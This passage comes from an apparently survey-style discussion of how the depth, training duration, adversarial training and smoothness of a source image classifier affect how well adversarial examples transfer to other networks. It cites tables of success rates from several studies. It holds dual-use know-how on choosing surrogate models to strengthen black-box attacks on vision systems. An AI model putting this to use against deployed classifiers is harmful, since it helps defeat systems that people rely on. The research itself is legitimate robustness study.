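Wu, Wang and colleagues call ResNet-152 their best ResNet source for single-step attacks, based on its average success rate over seven targets. ResNet-152 is one of those targets, and including the attack on itself raises its average from 29.4 to 35.4 per cent, an advantage no other ResNet could have had. They publish no single-step transfer rates for the other ResNets. In their ten-step test against Inception-v3, ResNet-152 was again the best ResNet source, but ResNet-34 beat both ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, so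 success did not rise steadily with depth.

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Liu and colleagues tested no ResNet smaller than ResNet-50, so they could not have seen an advantage for ResNet-18 or ResNet-34. The studies also used different step sizes and targets, and at least Liu and colleagues used a different release of the weights.

Only the MNIST experiment changed depth while keeping the layers' width and type the same, and even there the number of parameters grew with depth. The CIFAR-10 ResNets nearly isolate depth, since the deeper ones repeat the same kind of block more times. On ImageNet, ResNet-101 is deeper than ResNet-18 but also uses blocks of three convolutions instead of two, and DenseNet-161 is both wider and deeper than DenseNet-121. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 share a block type, but their accuracy rises with depth. The evidence for a large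 effect of depth alone is therefore strong only for small networks on handwritten digits.

### Stopping training early

How long a network is trained could matter as much as its final accuracy. On Benz and colleagues' artificial CIFAR-10 dataset, a batch-normalised ResNet-18 first relied on robust features and later switched to non-robust ones. A copy saved before such a switch might be a better source for attacks, but it would be less accurate, which could cancel the benefit.

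None of these studies saved a network at several points in training and compared how well attacks made on each copy transferred. Awad and colleagues used early stopping when they trained convolutional networks on adversarial images, choosing the stopping point by the loss on unaltered validation photographs. They did not also train the networks for a fixed time, so their results cannot show how early stopping affects transfer.

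### Slightly robust sources

The evidence for adversarial training is much better. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, studied ten ResNet-50 networks that differed in the strength of their adversarial training. Strength here means the largest Euclidean length of the changes made to images during training. It ranged from 0 (ordinary training) to 5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by less than a tenth of a grey level.

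The test used adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label. The attack took 300 steps, with momentum, random resizing and a blurred gradient, and could change each pixel value by up to 16 grey levels. The table gives the percentage of images classified as the chosen label when the attack directly maximised that label's score.

| Target | Strength 0 | Strength 0.1 | Strength 1 |
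|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| ResNet-50 (revised design) | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 22.9 | 52.5 | 47.2 |

A little adversarial training raised success rates on every target, but more of it reversed some of the gain. The best strength depends partly on the attack. With the usual cross-entropy loss, success on VGG-16 rose from 9.6 per cent at strength 0 to 59.4 at 0.1 and 69.3 at 1. On DenseNet-121, it rose from 40.5 to 78.8 and then fell to 69.9. Springer and colleagues also report that slight robustness improved untargeted transfer to every convolutional network they tested.

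The training made transfer both stronger and more even. Across the eight ordinary convolutional targets, the gap between the easiest and hardest to fool was 63 points with the ordinary source and 32 points with the source trained at strength 0.1. Transfer to DenseNet-121 increased least, probably because attacks made on the ordinary ResNet-50 already fooled it so often.

Springer and colleagues attribute the gain to shared features. They used 990 photographs to make inverted images that matched the source's internal responses to ten other photographs, then measured how closely a target's responses matched for the same pairs. For VGG-16, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.333 with an ordinary source to 0.528 at strength 0.1, then fell back to 0.333 at strength 5. They suggest that a slightly robust network uses features that many ordinary networks share, while a very robust one ignores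 some of the fragile features its targets rely on. Their scores are useful for comparing sources on one target but not for comparing targets. For example, the image-and-text network CLIP scored 0.529 with the ordinary source, but that source's targeted attacks hardly ever succeeded on it.

### Smoothness against alignment

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) offers a second explanation, arguing that adversarial training makes the source model's loss smoother but turns its input gradient away from those of ordinary target models.

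They measure smoothness by σ, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the pixels. A small σ means that the gradient changes little between nearby images. If an image sits at a local minimum of the loss, the first-order term vanishes, and the largest rise in loss within a Euclidean distance ε is about

½ · σ · ε²

Adversarial training penalises this rise, so it pushes σ down, and a larger ε strengthens the penalty. In the experiments, σ fell steeply at small training strengths and then levelled off, while gradient alignment declined gradually throughout. Transfer should therefore improve at first and later worsen, which matches the results.

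They attribute the loss of alignment to training on images unlike ordinary photographs. To test this, they altered the training data in four other ways, including label smoothing, which trains the network to have slightly less than full confidence in each label, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels. All four reduced alignment and generally reduced transfer.

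The source architecture was always ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each version had three copies, trained from different random seeds. The table gives untargeted transfer rates on ImageNette for an iterative attack limited to eight grey levels.

| Training of the ResNet-50 source | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 | 42.7 | 18.3 |
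| CutMix, strongest setting | 8.9 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| Label smoothing, weakest setting | 13.2 | 14.7 | 9.5 |
| Adversarial training | 52.1 | 68.7 | 59.3 |
| SAM | 58.7 | 72.8 | 42.3 |
| SAM and a penalty on input derivatives | 76.6 | 93.6 | 73.1 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights at which small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that SAM preserves alignment well, but that penalising the derivatives of the network's scores with respect to the pixels smooths better. Combining the two gave the best source model.

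In these results, the data alterations that gave the best accuracy on new images also gave the worst transfer, so a more accurate source is not always a better one. Label smoothing is common in ImageNet training, so attacks made on two published networks with the same architecture could transfer differently just because only one network was trained with it.

The benefit of adversarially training the source model also depends on the size of the attack, and may disappear when the permitted change is small. Against VGG-16 on ImageNette, it raised transfer by 3.5 points at a limit of four grey levels, 23.4 at eight and 34.8 at sixteen. On CIFAR-10 at four grey levels, adversarially training ResNet-18 lowered its transfer to DenseNet-121 from 70.7 to 65.3 per cent.

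### Adversarially trained sources and close relatives

Awad and colleagues tested four small source networks, each with ordinary and adversarial training, on larger targets trained in both ways. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and an iterative attack of up to 16 grey levels. At each step, the attack averages the gradient over darker copies of the image. Averaging their results over eight targets of each kind gives these error rates, in per cent:

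| Source | Ordinary source, ordinary targets | Robust source, ordinary targets | Ordinary source, robust targets | Robust source, robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 51.0 | 88.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.2 | 80.3 | 54.9 | 91.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 60.0 | 71.9 | 50.9 | 88.7 |
| ViT-Tiny (transformer) | 59.8 | 65.1 | 50.8 | 78.3 |

These rates include the targets' errors on unaltered photographs, which average 22 per cent for the ordinary targets and 36 per cent for the robust ones. Adversarial training of the source made its attacks on ordinary targets more effective in 27 of 32 pairs.

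The exceptions include closely related networks. Attacks crafted on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5 per cent, while those crafted on an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reduced it to 12.0 per cent. The same pattern appeared between EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B7, and between the small and large transformers. Awad and colleagues suggest that closely related networks learn such similar features that even perturbations of fine local texture transfer between them. Adversarial training reduces some of this detailed similarity but produces features that more architectures share.

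A more recent test produced far less transfer between robust networks. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, made adversarial CIFAR-10 images on three adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks and tested them on adversarially trained DenseNet-121 networks. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, and limited the change to each image to a Euclidean distance of 0.5. Of the images the DenseNets had classified correctly before the attack, they still classified 90.6 to 94.7 per cent correctly after it.

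The limit on perturbation size explains much of the difference. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it amounts to about 2.3 grey levels, compared with Awad and colleagues' limit of 16. In Wei and colleagues' tests using each model's own gradients, AutoAttack fooled similarly trained ResNet-18s on only about a fifth of the images they had classified correctly, so few images could be expected to transfer. Changing the source's adversarial training method changed each DenseNet's accuracy by at most two points. The test included no ordinarily trained source, so it cannot show whether adversarial training made ResNet-18 a better or worse source.

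### Training compared with architecture

Awad and colleagues tested every source against the same targets, so the effects of architecture and training can be compared directly. Among ordinarily trained sources, changing the architecture changed the average error of ordinary targets by up to 17 points, while adversarial training changed it by 3 to 12 points, depending on the source. On robust targets, adversarial training had a much larger effect than architecture. It added 27 to 38 points to the average error, while the four ordinarily trained sources differed by only four points.

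Training can have a larger effect when researchers deliberately choose it to help or hinder transfer. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' experiment, attacks made on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 between 9 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on how the ResNet-50 was trained. That range is much wider than the 30-point gap between DenseNet-121 and VGG-13 in Wu, Zhu and colleagues' FGSM results, but it comes from extreme training choices, a ten-class task and many-step attacks. Published ImageNet networks are usually trained more alike, so the range is an upper estimate of how much training could contribute to the differences between them.

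The closest evidence for FGSM itself comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who trained an Inception-v3 on single-step adversarial images generated from the model itself. After this training, its attacks on Inception-v4 succeeded eight points less often. The drop is about as large as the average gap by which ResNet-101 trails ResNet-18 as a source. However, the single-step training distorted the model's gradient, whereas the slightly robust ResNet-50s were trained on many-step attacks.
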